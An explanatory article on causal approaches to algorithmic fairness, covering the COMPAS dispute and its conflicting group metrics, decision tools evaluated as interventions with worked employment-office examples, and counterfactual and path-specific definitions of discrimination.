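# Causal approaches to algorithmic fairness: decision tools as interventions and their effects in use

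## What do accuracy and group metrics measure, and what do they leave out?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how computed scores affect the treatment of different groups of people, and how to tell whether that treatment is just. It usually focuses on decision tools, which are scores, labels or recommendations that an institution computes from data and uses to make decisions about individuals. Judges consult them when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, child-protection workers when deciding whether to investigate a report, hospitals when deciding which patients should get extra care, and employers when deciding whom to interview. More than 60% of the US population lives in places whose courts use risk assessment tools, according to a 2019 count cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

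Researchers who check decision tools for fairness have mostly compared statistics between groups, such as how often a tool wrongly flags black and white defendants. Other researchers study causes. Some ask whether a characteristic such as race or sex causes the decision, while others treat the tool as an intervention, like a new drug or law, and ask what changes once an institution starts using it. Both causal approaches are easier to follow once the statistics are clear, and the best-known dispute over these statistics concerns a county in Florida.

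### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a commercial tool sold by Northpointe (now part of equivant), rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County with their later records. The article begins with two petty thefts. Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old, and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, then dropped them when a woman ran after them. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery, shoplifted $86 worth of tools. COMPAS gave Borden an 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

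ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts behind the story. The reporters treated a new arrest within two years as reoffending and grouped scores of 5 and above as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
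| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

COMPAS made two kinds of mistake, and both favoured white defendants. Among people with no new arrest, it had put 45% of the black defendants (805 of 1,795) but only 23% of the white defendants (349 of 1,488) in the higher-risk class. Among people who did have a new arrest, it had classed 28% of the black defendants and 48% of the white defendants as low risk.

In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant rejected the charge of racial bias outright. It argued that a given rating meant about the same thing whoever received it. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) sets out this argument and confirms it on the same data. The table also roughly supports it. Of the defendants labeled higher-risk, 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants were arrested again.

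Neither side changed its position. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* pointed out that the gap in false alarms grew to three to one when only scores of 8 and above counted as high risk. It also argued that white defendants with a higher score were more likely to be rearrested than black defendants with one, but ProPublica's own counts contradict this (59% of white defendants against 63% of black defendants). A higher score did go with a larger increase in the odds of a new arrest for white defendants (2.23 times) than for black defendants (1.61 times), who started from higher odds.

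*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a mistake with screening dates left too many repeat offenders in the data, which raised the apparent two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake affects the 63% and 59%, which depend on how common rearrest is, but has little effect on the error rates that started the dispute.

### Four comparisons and why they conflict

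A group metric is a statistic, computed from scores or predictions, that an evaluator compares across groups. The usual ones can be defined using A for the group, R for the tool's score or label, and Y = 1 for the bad outcome, which here is a new arrest.

*Accuracy* is the share of people whose label matches what happened. From the table it is 64% for black defendants and 67% for white defendants. (The 61% that Angwin and colleagues made famous is something else, the share of all flagged people who had a new arrest.)

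*Equal selection rates*, also called demographic or statistical parity, require the tool to flag the same share of each group. COMPAS flagged 59% of the black defendants and 35% of the white ones. Hardt, Price and Srebro object in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) that a lender could meet this standard by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages matched. Even a perfect predictor fails this standard when the outcome is more common in one group.

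*Equalized odds*, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in its place, requires R to be independent of A among people with the same Y. For a yes-or-no label, this means that groups must have the same false positive rate (the share of people without the bad outcome who are flagged) and the same false negative rate (the share of people with the bad outcome who are missed), a requirement COMPAS did not meet.

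*Calibration* requires that, among people with the same score, the bad outcome be equally common in each group, so P(Y = 1 given R = r, A = a) should not depend on a. Predictive parity, the company's standard, requires the outcome to be equally common in each group only among the people above a chosen cut-off.

These standards conflict because new arrests were more common among the black defendants in the table (51%) than among the white defendants (39%). For a label to mean the same thing in both groups, the tool has to flag a larger share of the group with more arrests, and some of the extra flags fall on people who will have no new arrest. Such people also make up a smaller share of that group, so the mistaken flags affect a larger fraction of them, which raises the group's false positive rate.

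Chouldechova puts this in one line. Let p be the base rate (the share of a group with Y = 1), PPV the share of flagged people with Y = 1, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The formula follows from the definitions of the rates. The tool correctly flags a fraction p(1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the fraction of the group flagged in error, and dividing by 1 − p gives the false positive rate. If COMPAS were rebuilt so that, in both groups, 60% of flagged people had a new arrest and the tool missed 35% of those who would be arrested, the false positive rates would still differ. With the base rates in the table, they would be 46% for black defendants and 28% for white defendants.

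Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, study scores that are probabilities. They prove that a score can meet three conditions at once only if the tool predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal across groups: (1) the score is calibrated within each group, (2) people with the outcome have the same average score in each group, and (3) people without the outcome also have the same average score in each group. A score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The theorem also applies to a judge who assigns risks by hand.

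### What the table has no column for

Every number so far is calculated from three facts about each person: group, score and recorded outcome. Hardt and colleagues call tests that use only these facts "oblivious" and prove limits on what they can detect. For example, two insurers might score applicants for risk in different ways. The first uses a measure of the applicant's own conduct, such as a driving record, and adds a surcharge for members of a certain group. The second uses only a measure of poverty, which here is the only cause of claims; group is related to claims only because one group is poorer. Most people would judge the two insurers differently, but an oblivious test can't distinguish them if their data on group, score and outcome are identical, which is possible.

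Suppose A and Y are coded as +1 or −1, the log-odds of a claim in group A are 2A, and the conduct measure C is Y plus standard normal noise. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a claim given both group and conduct are then 2(A + C), which is twice the first insurer's score. Once that score is known, group membership adds no information about claims, and the same is true of the second insurer's score. If the poverty measure has the same distribution as A + C, no test that uses only group, score and outcome can distinguish the two insurers.

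The table also leaves out the judge's decision. Borden is one of the 805 people in the second row, and she would be there whether a judge jailed her, set a low bond or never looked at the score. The harm from a false positive depends on the decision that follows. Chouldechova notes that US federal courts use another score, the PCRA, to direct efforts at reducing risk, so a high rating there may bring help. To calculate harm from error rates, she has to assume that everyone above the cut-off gets the maximum penalty and everyone below it gets the minimum. Under that rule, the average difference in penalty between black and white defendants who did not reoffend is the gap between their false positive rates times the range of penalties. With the rates in the table and a range of ten months, the difference is about two months. If the judges had ignored the scores, this difference would have been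 zero, but the table would be the same.

The table also records outcomes only under the decision each person received. People in jail can't be arrested in the community, which distorts the error rates, a problem that has its own remedies. The table also omits the practice that the tool replaced. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a predictive model, which in bail hearings is to rely on the judge's discretion. False alarm rates of 45% and 23% could be better or worse than those of unaided judges. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts research on pretrial tools by the variables each study covers, and the benchmarking studies of COMPAS cover only case information, scores and outcomes.

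### Potential outcomes and causal diagrams

Statisticians use potential outcomes to describe what would have happened under a different decision. Let D = 1 if a judge detains a defendant and D = 0 if the judge releases them. Let Y = 1 if the defendant misses court or faces a new arrest, and Y = 0 otherwise. Each defendant has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if detained and Y(0) if released, and the effect of detention on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). A judge cannot both detain and release the same person, so researchers observe only one of these outcomes for each defendant. They therefore estimate averages over many people, such as the average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. A negative average effect means that detention reduces the share of defendants who miss court or face a new arrest.

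A causal diagram uses arrows to show which variables directly affect which others. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) draw one for college admissions. Race affects a student's educational opportunities. Opportunities affect the student's preparation and admissions test score, and preparation also affects the score. The committee sees only race and the test score, and bases its decision on them. Whether the student later graduates depends on preparation and the committee's decision.

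Opportunities and test score are *mediators* between race and the decision, meaning that they lie on a path by which race affects the decision. Preparation raises the chance of admission, through the test, and also the chance of graduating, so admitted students would graduate more often than rejected ones even if admission had no effect on graduation. A common cause like this is called a *confounder*. The usual remedy is to compare people who are alike on the confounder, or on the variables through which it affects the decision. Here, that means comparing students of the same race with the same test score.

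The same adjustment, applied to a mediator, blocks part of the effect under study. ProPublica's second main finding has this problem. Its regression held constant age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, and found black defendants 45% more likely to get a higher score. Angwin and colleagues wrote that the test "isolated the effect of race". But if race affects a person's criminal history, for example through where police patrol, then criminal history is a mediator, and holding it constant removes that part of the effect. Later reoffending happens after the score is given. The 45% figure is a real association, but it is hard to interpret as an effect of race.

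### Three assumptions

Suppose a court puts some defendants under supervision (D = 1), releases the rest without conditions, and wants to know whether supervision prevents missed court dates. Of 100 people who have missed court before, it supervises 80, of whom 32 miss again; 10 of the other 20 do. Of 100 people with clean records it supervises 20, of whom 2 miss court, along with 16 of the other 80. Overall, 34% of supervised people and 26% of unsupervised people miss court, so supervision looks harmful. Within each class it cuts the rate by ten points, from 50% to 40% and from 20% to 10%. Averaging the within-class differences gives the effect:

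E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[ E(Y given D = 1, X) − E(Y given D = 0, X) ],

where X is the case information, here the record of missed dates. The left side contains outcomes that nobody observed and the right side only recorded data. Three assumptions make the two equal.

The first is *consistency without interference*. Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the decision the person received. It fails if one name covers several treatments. Liu and colleagues write that supervised release meant electronic monitoring in Cook County, Illinois, while a pilot in Queens, New York, offered counsellors and social services. Data that pooled the two would have no single Y(1). Interference means that a decision about one person changes another person's outcome. In a child-protection office with a fixed staff, investigating one family leaves caseworkers less time for the others.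 Liu and colleagues point to a digital health programme that did well in a pilot but failed in a larger trial because it had too few staff for its patients.

The second, *overlap*, requires people with any given case information X to have some chance of each decision, so P(D = d given X) must be above zero for both values of d. If judges detain everyone charged with murder, the records contain no evidence of how murder defendants behave on release. Similarly, if a child-protection office investigates every report about an injured infant, its records contain no evidence of what happens when such a report isn't investigated.

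The last assumption is *no unmeasured confounding*, which means that among people with the same X, the decision must be unrelated to the potential outcomes. This is the assumption most likely to fail in a courtroom or a caseworker's office. A judge may notice a defendant's demeanour, or a caseworker may hear something in a caller's voice. If those impressions affect the decision and also predict the risk, then people with identical files who received different decisions already differed in risk. Analysts cannot detect this problem from the data, because the data don't record the impressions. Assigning decisions at random removes the problem, but courts can seldom randomize who goes to jail.

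### Two causal questions

With these tools, an evaluator can ask two questions that were impossible to answer from the COMPAS table. The first is whether the characteristic causes the decision. Would this defendant have received the same decision if they had been of another race, and everything that race affects, or perhaps only some of it, had changed too? Here the evaluator imagines changing A. The second question is what effect the tool has. Here the evaluator imagines changing Z, which is 1 where the tool is in use and 0 where the older practice continues, and the answer is a difference in decisions, in outcomes, or in the gaps between groups.

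Nilforoshan and colleagues draw a related distinction between causal definitions of fairness that limit the effect of group membership on decisions and those that limit disparities in light of what would happen under a different decision. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness (2018)* adds that causal reasoning can be used to help design interventions that reduce disparities and improve overall outcomes, rather than to define fairness.

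Whether a tool uses race does not determine whether it widens racial disparities. A risk score might give the same rating to any two people who differ only in race, yet introducing it could still widen the gap in detention if judges followed its release recommendations more often for white defendants than for black defendants. A hospital might deliberately include race in a tool, making race a cause of its decisions, and so get care to patients who had gone without it.

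## What changes when a decision tool is treated as an intervention?

The dispute over COMPAS produced an early argument for studying what risk scores do, and not only how well they predict. In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) objected that both sides assumed risk assessments were meant to predict. They saw the tools' purpose, rather than their bias or accuracy, as the central ethical question, and asked whether courts should use them to forecast who will commit a crime or to find out what would make a crime less likely.

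The US criminal justice system has used some form of risk assessment since the 1920s, and the purpose has changed more than once. The first assessments were clinical interviews meant to find a suitable treatment. In the 1970s, when many officials had stopped believing that treatment worked, tools based on regression replaced the interviews. Regression finds the weights on a set of facts that best predict an outcome. The tools used facts such as age and criminal record, which predict rearrest but which no programme can change. From the 1980s, designers added facts that a programme might change, such as unemployment and drug use, although many of these predicted less well.

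Adding them did not make the tools a good guide to treatment, because a factor can predict an outcome without causing it. In an example Barabas and colleagues take from Prins and Reich, intensive policing leads to more rearrests and also makes people resent the police. Resentment then predicts rearrest, so a tool might list it as a problem to treat. But if the policing stays the same, changing people's attitudes will not reduce rearrests. Barabas and colleagues would use machine learning to suggest possible causes, then test them in experiments where feasible, as drug companies must. They cite a survey that found only 16% of criminal justice interventions had gone through a randomized evaluation.

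Barabas and colleagues also apply this argument to pretrial release, which looks like a pure forecasting task. High bail often keeps people in jail, and they cite evidence that it raises reoffending in the long run, so a judge who sets bail is changing the risk as well as responding to it.

### From policy to outcome

Barabas and colleagues describe experiments that test treatments, such as therapy or supervision. Liu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the decision tool itself. Their working paper treats the introduction of a predictive model as a change of programme, like a new benefit or a new way of teaching. In June 2026, Raji and colleagues summarised the argument as a chain from a policy change to an outcome.

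Suppose an employment office adopts a tool, so that Z changes from 0 to 1. The tool uses each claimant's work history and other case information (X) to estimate the probability (R) that the claimant will still be out of work in a year. A cut-off turns this score into a category, "high risk" or "low risk". A caseworker sees the category and decides whether to offer training (D). A year later the claimant either has work or is long-term unemployed (Y = 1).

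Z covers both the software and the organisation's choices about who sees the score, where the cut-offs lie, which actions are available and how closely staff must follow the recommendation. Under a Kentucky law that took effect in 2011, judges had to consider a defendant's risk level and give a reason if they did not release a low- or moderate-risk defendant without a cash bond. Printing the same score in the case file without these requirements would be a different policy change, and might have different effects.

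The way a tool displays its risk categories can also matter. Liu and colleagues note that a chart for the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, once marked the higher-risk categories in red, even though defendants in those categories had a low absolute risk. The current chart uses shades of green.

Decision tools often fail to change outcomes because staff don't act on their output. In a large Swiss pilot, researchers randomized which caseworkers could see a tool's suggestion of the best employment programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions. Staff may also stop responding to a tool that raises too many alarms. The Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital tool, raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

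Raji and colleagues argue that a tool can affect outcomes only by influencing decisions. Telling a caseworker that a claimant's risk is 80% does not, on its own, find the claimant a job. This assumption can be written as an equation. Let D(Z=1) be the decision a person would receive with the tool in use, and D(Z=0) the decision under the older practice. Define Y(Z=1) and Y(Z=0) in the same way, while Y(1) and Y(0) remain the outcomes with and without the decision itself, here training. If one person's training does not affect another person's outcome, then

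Y(Z=1) − Y(Z=0) = [D(Z=1) − D(Z=0)] × [Y(1) − Y(0)].

The first bracket is zero for anyone who would receive the same decision with or without the tool, and the second is zero for anyone whose outcome does not depend on the decision. A tool therefore does not change the outcome for a claimant who would have got training anyway, or for one who would have found work without training.

The assumption can fail when other people learn the score. Chicago's police had a "Strategic Subjects List" of people an algorithm rated as likely to be involved in violence, and Liu and colleagues write that the list stigmatized the people on it. An evaluator can keep the equation only by counting disclosure of the score as one of the decisions.

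Researchers in different fields tend to study different parts of the chain. For pretrial tools, Raji and colleagues divide the work roughly as follows.

| Kind of study | Variables | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking of scores | X, R, Y | How well the score predicts |
| Laboratory studies of judgement | R, category, D | How people respond to a score and its presentation |
| Comparisons of decisions with and without the tool | Z, D | Whether the tool changes decisions, and for whom |
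| Experiments that show or withhold the score | Z, D, Y | The tool's effects on decisions and outcomes |
| Studies of pretrial detention | D, Y | What detention does to defendants |

A study that compares only outcomes with and without the tool can help an organisation decide whether to keep it, but not how to improve it. If an employment tool has no effect, caseworkers may be ignoring it, or they may be following it and sending people to useless training. The employment office would need to change how staff use the tool if they are ignoring it, and change the training if they are following it. The data needed to tell which is happening are often missing. New York City, for instance, publishes a detailed evaluation of its pretrial tool's predictions, but does not publish how judges' release decisions vary with the score.

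### Effects on groups and on gaps

The same reasoning extends to fairness between groups. The effect of the tool on group a is the average difference it makes to that group's outcomes:

effect on group a = E[Y(Z=1) − Y(Z=0) given A = a].

Since Y = 1 is the bad outcome, a negative effect is an improvement. Suppose group b starts with the higher rate of the bad outcome. The outcome gap is b's rate minus a's rate, and subtracting the gap without the tool from the gap with it gives

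change in the gap = effect on group b − effect on group a.

The gap can therefore grow even when the tool helps both groups, if it helps group b less.

In a hypothetical example, two groups each contain 1,000 jobseekers. Without help, 40% of the first group and 50% of the second would become long-term unemployed. In each group, the tool flags 70% of these people and 20% of those who would have found work anyway. Its error rates are the same for both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. It correctly flags 280 people in the first group and 350 in the second. At first, the caseworkers offer training to everyone it flags.

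Now suppose that training prevents long-term unemployment for half of the correctly flagged people in the first group (140 people) but only a tenth in the second (35 people), perhaps because there are few jobs where the second group lives. The long-term unemployment rates fall to 26% and 46.5%, and the gap roughly doubles. The table also shows two cases in which training works equally well in both groups. In one of these, caseworkers act on 90% of the flags in the first group but only 60% in the second.

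| | First group | Second group | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| Training averts half of flagged cases in the first group, a tenth in the second | 26% | 46.5% | 20.5 |
| Training averts half in both groups | 26% | 32.5% | 6.5 |
| Training averts half in both, but staff act on 90% and 60% of flags | 27.4% | 39.5% | 12.1 |

The predictions and error rates are identical in the last three rows. In this example the effect on a group is

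−(base rate) × (share of future cases flagged) × (share of flags acted on) × (share of cases averted).

For the second group in the last row, this is −0.50 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.50, or −10.5 points. Equalized odds requires the second factor to be the same in both groups but does not restrict the last two. The formula assumes that caseworkers' choices are unrelated to who would benefit. If they overrode the tool mainly for people whom training would not help, the loss would be smaller. Such unequal responses between groups occurred after the Kentucky law took effect, when judges were more lenient toward white defendants than toward black defendants with the same risk level.

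The change in the gap can also mislead if it is read without the two effects behind it. In the second row the gap has grown by 10.5 points, yet both groups are better off than with no help. Cancelling the training would bring the gap back to 10 points and leave 175 more people long-term unemployed. A policy can make groups more equal by making people worse off, which philosophers call the levelling-down objection. In *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, Zezulka and Genin (2024) also use long-term unemployment as their example when they argue for moving from fair predictions to fair outcomes.

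### Compared with what?

So far the example has assumed that nobody received help before the tool arrived. But employment offices and housing agencies usually already have a way of choosing whom to help, and the tool's effect depends on that method. In *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, Johnson and Zhang (2022) ask which method an algorithm would replace. Much of the earlier research had compared algorithms with human judgement, but Johnson and Zhang found that US social programmes mostly rely on written rules, which they call categorical prioritization. Officials choose which attributes should count, turn measures such as income into category labels such as "below the poverty line", and decide by hand which categories come first. Johnson and Zhang studied this process in waiting lists for housing vouchers and in formulas for funding schools.

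Suppose the employment office had such a rule, which gave priority for training to a district where most of the second group lives. The rule reached 50% of future cases in the first group and 80% in the second, and training averted half of the cases it reached. Both groups then had a long-term unemployment rate of 30%. If the office replaces the rule with the tool and staff act on every flag, the rates become 26% and 32.5%. Compared with no help, the tool narrows the gap from 10 points to 6.5. Compared with the rule, it opens a gap of 6.5 points and leaves 25 more people in the second group long-term unemployed, but 15 fewer people overall. The office would have to weigh the gap against the lower total.

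The comparison can also favour the tool. Johnson and Zhang argue that researchers have paid too little attention to the drawbacks of categorical rules and to the potential of algorithms to narrow inequalities. A predictive tool at least requires someone to name an outcome, while categorical rules can be written without one. Liu and colleagues describe housing priority categories that combined ideas about who deserves help with a preference for local residents and a concern for health, with no formal statement of what the vouchers were supposed to achieve.

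Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, call this analysis insightful but doubt that the faults of written rules are inevitable. Officials can test a rule, and for many tasks a simple formula worked out by hand predicts about as well as machine learning. On this view, an agency should compare a new tool with an improved rule as well as with its current rule. *A Baseline that Matters* compares categorical rules with a set of models that all have nearly the best accuracy, since such models may still differ in whom they favour.

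Other options may not involve choosing people. In the jobseeker example, the tool flags 850 of the 2,000 people. If the office could afford to train everyone, and training averted half of all future cases, the rates would be 20% and 25%, and the 5-point gap would be smaller than with the tool. Raji and colleagues cite research in which expanding access did more for welfare than improving predictions. Comparing a tool with existing practice shows whether it is an improvement, but not whether the agency could have spent the money better.

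Existing practice may also change when a tool is introduced. New Jersey introduced its pretrial tool as part of a larger reform that included a commitment to abolish money bail, so the fall in its jail population does not by itself measure the tool's effect.

### Outcomes and procedure

The tool in the example also flags 220 people by mistake, 120 in the first group and 100 in the second. They would have found work anyway, so if training does them no harm, flagging them does not affect the outcome gap. But training may be compulsory. The US Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services programme required unemployment claimants to attend services if a model predicted they were likely to use up their benefits. Someone sent to a course because of an error in their work history may reasonably want to see the record and have it corrected, but the outcome gap does not measure whether they can.

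Wang and colleagues use cases like this to build a broader objection to "predictive optimization", their term for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They collected 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight in detail, including COMPAS and a child-protection tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They looked for seven shortcomings in each and found at least partial evidence of all seven.

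One of these is a lack of contestability, meaning that people have no effective way to challenge a decision. Wang and colleagues argue that to contest a decision, a person needs an explanation, access to the data and details of the model, and someone who can review the case and correct it. This takes staff time, which reduces the savings that made the tool attractive. None of the eight systems seemed to offer enough contestability. In one severe case that Wang and colleagues describe, a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, many based on incorrect data that the parents could not correct.

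Due process, the legal requirement of a fair procedure before the state takes something away, raises the same problem. Liu and colleagues describe a lawsuit by disabled people in Idaho whose Medicaid assistance the state had cut by 20–30% without explanation. The state and a private company fought to withhold the booklet that assessors used to compute the scores, although the claimants needed it to challenge errors. Even if the cuts had not affected anyone's health, the claimants could still have objected to how the state made them.

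Wang and colleagues also imagine a state that abolishes its minimum driving age and requires every licence applicant to pass a statistical risk evaluation as well as a driving test. Accidents fall at first. But families cannot plan, because nobody knows in advance when a teenager will qualify. Applicants who are refused can appeal, but they have no explanation to argue against.

In their February 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate", so developers should have to show that a tool is not harmful before anyone uses it. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they say instead that their concerns cause it to "fail on its own terms". The presumption depends on generalizing from eight systems that they chose partly because the stakes were high. For one of these, the life-insurance tool Velogica, they had only partial or circumstantial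 evidence on all seven points, which they attribute to secrecy and a lack of research. They do distinguish between uses, saying that a tool needs more justification when a government runs it, when people cannot go elsewhere, when the consequences are serious, and when it imposes a burden such as jail rather than offering an opportunity.

The four people who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization* also co-wrote Liu and colleagues' working paper, so this is not a dispute between two separate camps. *Against Predictive Optimization* lists seven shortcomings, the first of which is that good predictions may not lead to good decisions, and one remedy it suggests is to evaluate decisions as interventions. Liu and colleagues accept that many important decisions require appeals or human review. They answer the procedural objection by arguing that evaluators should measure a tool's full effects, including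 its effects on procedure, before judging whether it is an improvement. Raji and colleagues repeat this in their conclusion.

An evaluator can do part of this with the same methods, by comparing outcomes with and without the tool. The comparison could cover how many people receive a reason for the decision, how long it takes to correct a mistake, and whether appeals succeed equally often in each group. The older practice may do badly on these measures too. A defendant may get no clearer explanation from a judge relying on intuition than from a score. Wang and colleagues also concede that a flawed tool may be legitimate if every alternative would cause serious harm.

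But how much a procedure should count is a moral question that measurement can't answer. Liu and colleagues warn that evaluations tend to undervalue things that are hard to quantify, such as dignity and autonomy. Someone who thinks the state owes every defendant an explanation before jailing them will object to an unexplained score even if it reduces both crime and the racial gap in detention. An experiment could estimate how much more crime or inequality would result from giving up the score, but not whether an explanation is worth that increase.

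## What does it mean for a protected characteristic to cause a decision?

A rejected applicant may complain that the college or employer would have accepted them if they had been of another race or sex. No explanation of the score would settle this complaint. Researchers call such traits protected characteristics because the law forbids discrimination based on them. To test the complaint, researchers must decide what else in the applicant's life would have been different if their race or sex had been different. The definitions below assume that race can be a cause, which some critics doubt.

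### Counterfactual fairness

The best-known definition comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A prediction is counterfactually fair if the person would have received the same one as a member of another group. For someone in group a with case information x, this means

P(R(A=a) = r given X = x, A = a) = P(R(A=a′) = r given X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction r and every other group a′. Here R(A=a′) is the prediction the person would have received in group a′. Both sides keep the person's actual group and case information after the word "given", because these facts are evidence about who the person is.

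To calculate the right-hand side, an analyst needs a causal diagram and an equation for each variable. The equation gives the variable's value from its direct causes and from background factors that nobody recorded. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Infer the person's background factors from the recorded facts.
2. Change the characteristic in the equations and leave the background factors alone.
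3. Recompute everything that depends on the characteristic, including the prediction.

Suppose a college admits everyone who scores at least 60 on a test. Members of an advantaged group score S = U, where U is a background factor such as academic ability. Members of a disadvantaged group went to worse schools and score S = U − 10. The college rejects a disadvantaged applicant who scored 55. The rejection is not counterfactually fair, because her background factor is U = 65 and she would have scored 65 and been admitted if she had belonged to the advantaged group.

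The college never looked at her group, so hiding group membership from the admissions office would change nothing. To treat her as it would have treated her in the other group, the college has to know her group and work out her U. Admitting everyone with a U of at least 60 means setting the pass mark at 50 for the disadvantaged group and 60 for the advantaged group. Comparing her with an advantaged applicant who scored 55 would also be a mistake, because that applicant's U is only 55.

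Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the characteristic does not affect, directly or indirectly. Few recorded facts about a person meet this condition, so analysts usually have to estimate background factors. In one of their examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so an insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges them. If the insurer adds race to a linear model, it can separate the effect of race on car colour from the effect of aggression, which removes the overcharge.

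They also tried the method on survey data from 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and admission test scores. One fair model assumed that an unrecorded factor, "knowledge", influenced all three. The other used the parts of the earlier grades and test scores that race and sex did not predict. The typical prediction error was 0.873 for a full model using all the data, 0.894 for one without race and sex, 0.929 for the first fair model and 0.918 for the second. The fair models' errors were only 5–6% larger than the full model's. However, Silva (2024), one of the four people who proposed counterfactual fairness, notes in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that these data are noisy, which suggests that even the full model had little accuracy to lose.

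Silva takes more seriously the worry that admission could harm the applicant with U = 65. If poor schooling also makes the college's courses harder for her, she may fail and lose time and money. Silva replies that institutions could share this burden, for example by helping struggling students move to a more suitable programme. Counterfactual fairness does not measure the effect of admission on her later outcome, so it cannot show whether admission would help her.

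### Which paths are acceptable?

Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of the characteristic on the decision, including those that many people would accept. Path-specific fairness, which Nabi and Shpitser (2018) and Chiappa (2019) helped to develop, rules out only the effects along chosen arrows of the causal diagram. The analyst changes the characteristic along those arrows and leaves it unchanged along the others.

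Suppose that, in the admissions diagram from Nilforoshan and colleagues, 6 of the applicant's 10 lost points come from weaker preparation and 4 directly from poorer opportunities, such as a lack of test coaching. A committee that accepts preparation as a fair basis for selection would correct only for the lack of coaching. Her score would rise from 55 to 59, and she would still be rejected. A committee that also objected to the effect of bad schools on preparation would raise her score to 65 and admit her. The committees agree on the facts but disagree about which effects of disadvantage a college should correct for.

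The standard example of this problem is admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but in 1975 Bickel and colleagues showed that women had applied to more competitive departments. Among people applying to the same department, women were slightly more likely to get in, as Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) recount in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. These invented figures have the same pattern:

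| | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less competitive department | 800 | 480 (60%) | 300 | 195 (65%) |
| More competitive department | 200 | 40 (20%) | 700 | 175 (25%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 520 (52%) | 1,000 | 370 (37%) |

Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) worked out how to divide a gap like this one by its causes, and Plecko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, built a general framework on the idea. Let A = 1 for men and 0 for women, let D = 1 mean admission, and let M be the mediators, here the choice of department. D(A=1, M(A=0)) is then the decision for a woman whom the university treats as a man but who applies where she would have applied as a woman. The gap between men and women is the sum of three parts:

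direct effect = P(D(A=1, M(A=0)) = 1 given A = 0) − P(D(A=0) = 1 given A = 0)

indirect effect = P(D(A=1) = 1 given A = 0) − P(D(A=1, M(A=0)) = 1 given A = 0)

spurious effect = P(D(A=1) = 1 given A = 1) − P(D(A=1) = 1 given A = 0)

If the departments had admitted women at the men's rates, 320 of the 1,000 women would have got in (60% of 300 plus 20% of 700). The direct effect is therefore 32% − 37%, or −5 points, so treating the women as men would have lowered their admission rate. If the women had also chosen departments as the men did, 52% would have got in, so the indirect effect is 52% − 32%, or 20 points. The two effects add up to the 15-point gap.

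The spurious effect is zero here because the example assumes that nothing affects both an applicant's sex and the decision. Spurious effects matter more for race, because where people are born is related to their race and may also affect a risk score. This can produce a gap in scores between racial groups even if race has no effect on the score.

The estimate of the direct effect depends on how reliable the comparison within departments is. If only the strongest women applied to the competitive department, a 25% admission rate could hide bias against them.

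But even with perfect data, someone would have to decide whether the 20-point indirect effect is discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable "resolving" if people accept the characteristic's influence on it as non-discriminatory. If choice of department is a resolving variable, the university has done nothing wrong. Plecko and Bareinboim suggest that society may be to blame for the incentives behind women's choices even if the university isn't. That defence would be weaker if the departments had discouraged women from applying, or if the university had kept places scarce in the subjects that women preferred. The table would be the same in all these cases. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes marking variables as a matter of "deliberate judgment calls".

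Kilbertus and colleagues offer two starting points for making these choices. A sceptic treats every path from the characteristic to the decision as suspect unless it runs through a resolving variable, which is one the characteristic influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Someone with a benevolent view accepts every path unless it runs through a proxy, such as a person's name or the language they speak at home.

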